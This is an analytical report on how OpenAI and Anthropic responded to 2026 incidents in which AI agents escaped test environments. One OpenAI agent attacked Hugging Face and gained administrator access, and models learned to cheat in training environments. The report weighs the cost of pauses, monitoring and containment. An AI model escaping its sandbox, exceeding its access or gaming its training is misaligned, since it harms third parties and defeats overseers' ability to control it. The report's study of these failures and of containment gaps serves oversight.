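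According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. That would be four times the target, if the alert was serious enough for the target to apply. The date was a Sunday, so thin weekend staffing may explain the delay, but the reviewers may also have been slow to understand what was happening.

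OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system helps only after someone decides to give the order.

### What the pauses cost

Time may have been the largest resource the companies gave up. Besides its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, IT之家 reports. OpenAI wrote in a 30 November essay that this stop put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

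Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. Suppose the paused work normally uses $10 million of computing a day. A 14-day pause wastes $140 million if the machines sit idle, but only $28 million if the company can use four-fifths of them for something equally valuable. Neither figure includes revenue lost if a model comes out later, which could be far larger. OpenAI's two pauses also covered different work, so adding them up to get 25 lost days would be misleading.

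A pause shows that a company will give something up for safety, but it is poor evidence of how much the company normally spends on security. OpenAI might have needed a shorter pause if it had built its monitoring a year earlier. A long pause can therefore suggest that a company spent too little earlier, as well as that it takes the problem seriously.

OpenAI also spent engineering time rebuilding its research systems. In August it had to review its paused research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers the later changes. IT之家 reports that the company restructured its internal research systems, disconnected the training environments for its most capable models from the live internet, and put several layers of isolation around them. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour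 throughout training, which slows releases.

None of these disclosures includes a number of engineers. OpenAI also said it was "strengthening" its safeguards, with tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments. The closest it came to giving a budget was a statement, quoted in the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that it was "investing significantly more" in intervening quickly when models misbehave.

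### Guarding weights and containing agents

Most of this spending went on containing the companies' own models, whereas the security standards in their frameworks mostly address theft. The two problems overlap, but a company can be good at one and bad at the other. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its August post, listing its own models "hacking out" as a risk in addition to the usual one of weight theft.

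RAND's example of a limit on outgoing data, 400 kilobytes an hour, would protect a model's weights very well but do almost nothing to protect Hugging Face. At that rate, a thief would need centuries to copy a one-terabyte model, but an agent could send a 20-kilobyte attack program to another company in three minutes.

| Disclosed measure | Against thieves | Against the company's own agents |
|---|---|---|
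| Fewer accounts with standing access (Anthropic) | Helps directly | Helps if an agent could have used those accounts |
| Blocking outgoing traffic by default (Anthropic) | Helps | Helps |
| Automatic blocking of escape attempts in tests (Anthropic) | Does little | Main purpose |
| Monitoring at about 20% overhead (OpenAI) | Helps mainly if the thief works through an agent | Main purpose |
| Isolated research workloads (OpenAI) | Helps somewhat | Main purpose |
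| Stronger protection and encryption of weights (OpenAI) | Main purpose | Helps if an agent tries to copy them |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) includes the last measure in a list of controls but doesn't say what it involved or cost. Anthropic doesn't say how it divided its 150 engineers between the two problems.

The incidents don't show that either company failed to protect its model weights. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the incidents it reported on 30 July, because they happened in a third party's test environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. By the same logic, OpenAI's 20% figure is very weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model from OpenAI.

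The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An agent with that access might also be able to reach the model weights, although the state doesn't claim in its summary of the attack that one did.

### What a reader of the frameworks could have expected

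OpenAI's framework required security controls during development for models designated High, but it required safeguards to reduce a model's wider risks during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI didn't designate any model Critical until September. Before then, the framework did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor everything a model did in an internal test, a gap that a careful reader could have spotted.

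OpenAI's agents attacked another company for two and a half days. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The High standard includes log analysis and people on call day and night, so readers could reasonably have expected someone at OpenAI to notice the attack.

The amounts would have been even harder to predict. Nothing in OpenAI's framework suggests that monitoring would add a fifth to the cost of the inference it covers. A reader of Anthropic's old policy might have expected a company of 3,000 to have 150 to 300 permanent security staff, but not that it would also need to borrow 150 product engineers. Anthropic's Roadmap included a goal of broad security improvements by July 2027, but nothing in it suggested that the company would stop most new product work to make such improvements.

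On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment, which the press reported as a rewrite. OpenAI was still using the old version on 1 September, when it applied that version's Critical threshold to Astra. In early November the newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* page were about Control Room, a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers, so the April 2025 text was apparently still in force. A new version could easily include the 30-minute target and a minimum share of computing for monitoring, since OpenAI has already published both figures.

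### Whether the companies had spent too little before

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. His complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it broke its internal policies. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

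The evidence against Anthropic is similar. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for roughly three months, until Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

Anthropic's August post also describes what looks like an overloaded review team. By spring, the company was creating training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each one the automated system flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say it had too few reviewers, and their job was to stop models from learning to cheat, not to prevent theft. But a shortage of staff would cause much the same problems.

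The companies can reply that they acted as the risks changed, which is the purpose of a framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI announced a pause in some Astra work the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, although Astra had no part in the attack. Anthropic moved its engineers before it had any incident to explain.

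Both readings are partly right. Anthropic's April effort fits the favourable one well because it was expensive, voluntary and early, although the company was admittedly catching up. Its failure to monitor evaluations fits the critical one better. Anthropic built and deployed automatic blocking for its own tests within about a month of disclosing the incidents, so it probably hadn't lacked the money or skill to do so earlier.

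OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped had no monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. That would be a forecasting error rather than a decision to save money, but the two are hard to separate. Monitoring adds 20% to the cost of a workload, so the people who would pay for it have a reason to believe a model is harmless.

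Outside evidence about staff is also inconclusive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now lead the work, and nobody appears to have lost a job, so it isn't clear that OpenAI assigned fewer people to it.

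Internal requests for security staff or computing power, and managers' answers to them, would be much better evidence. Embedded evaluators and California's investigators might see some of these, though the state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while admitting to investigators that there had been more than 80. If that is right, it would be unwise to assume that the companies' few figures on resources are any more complete than that public count.
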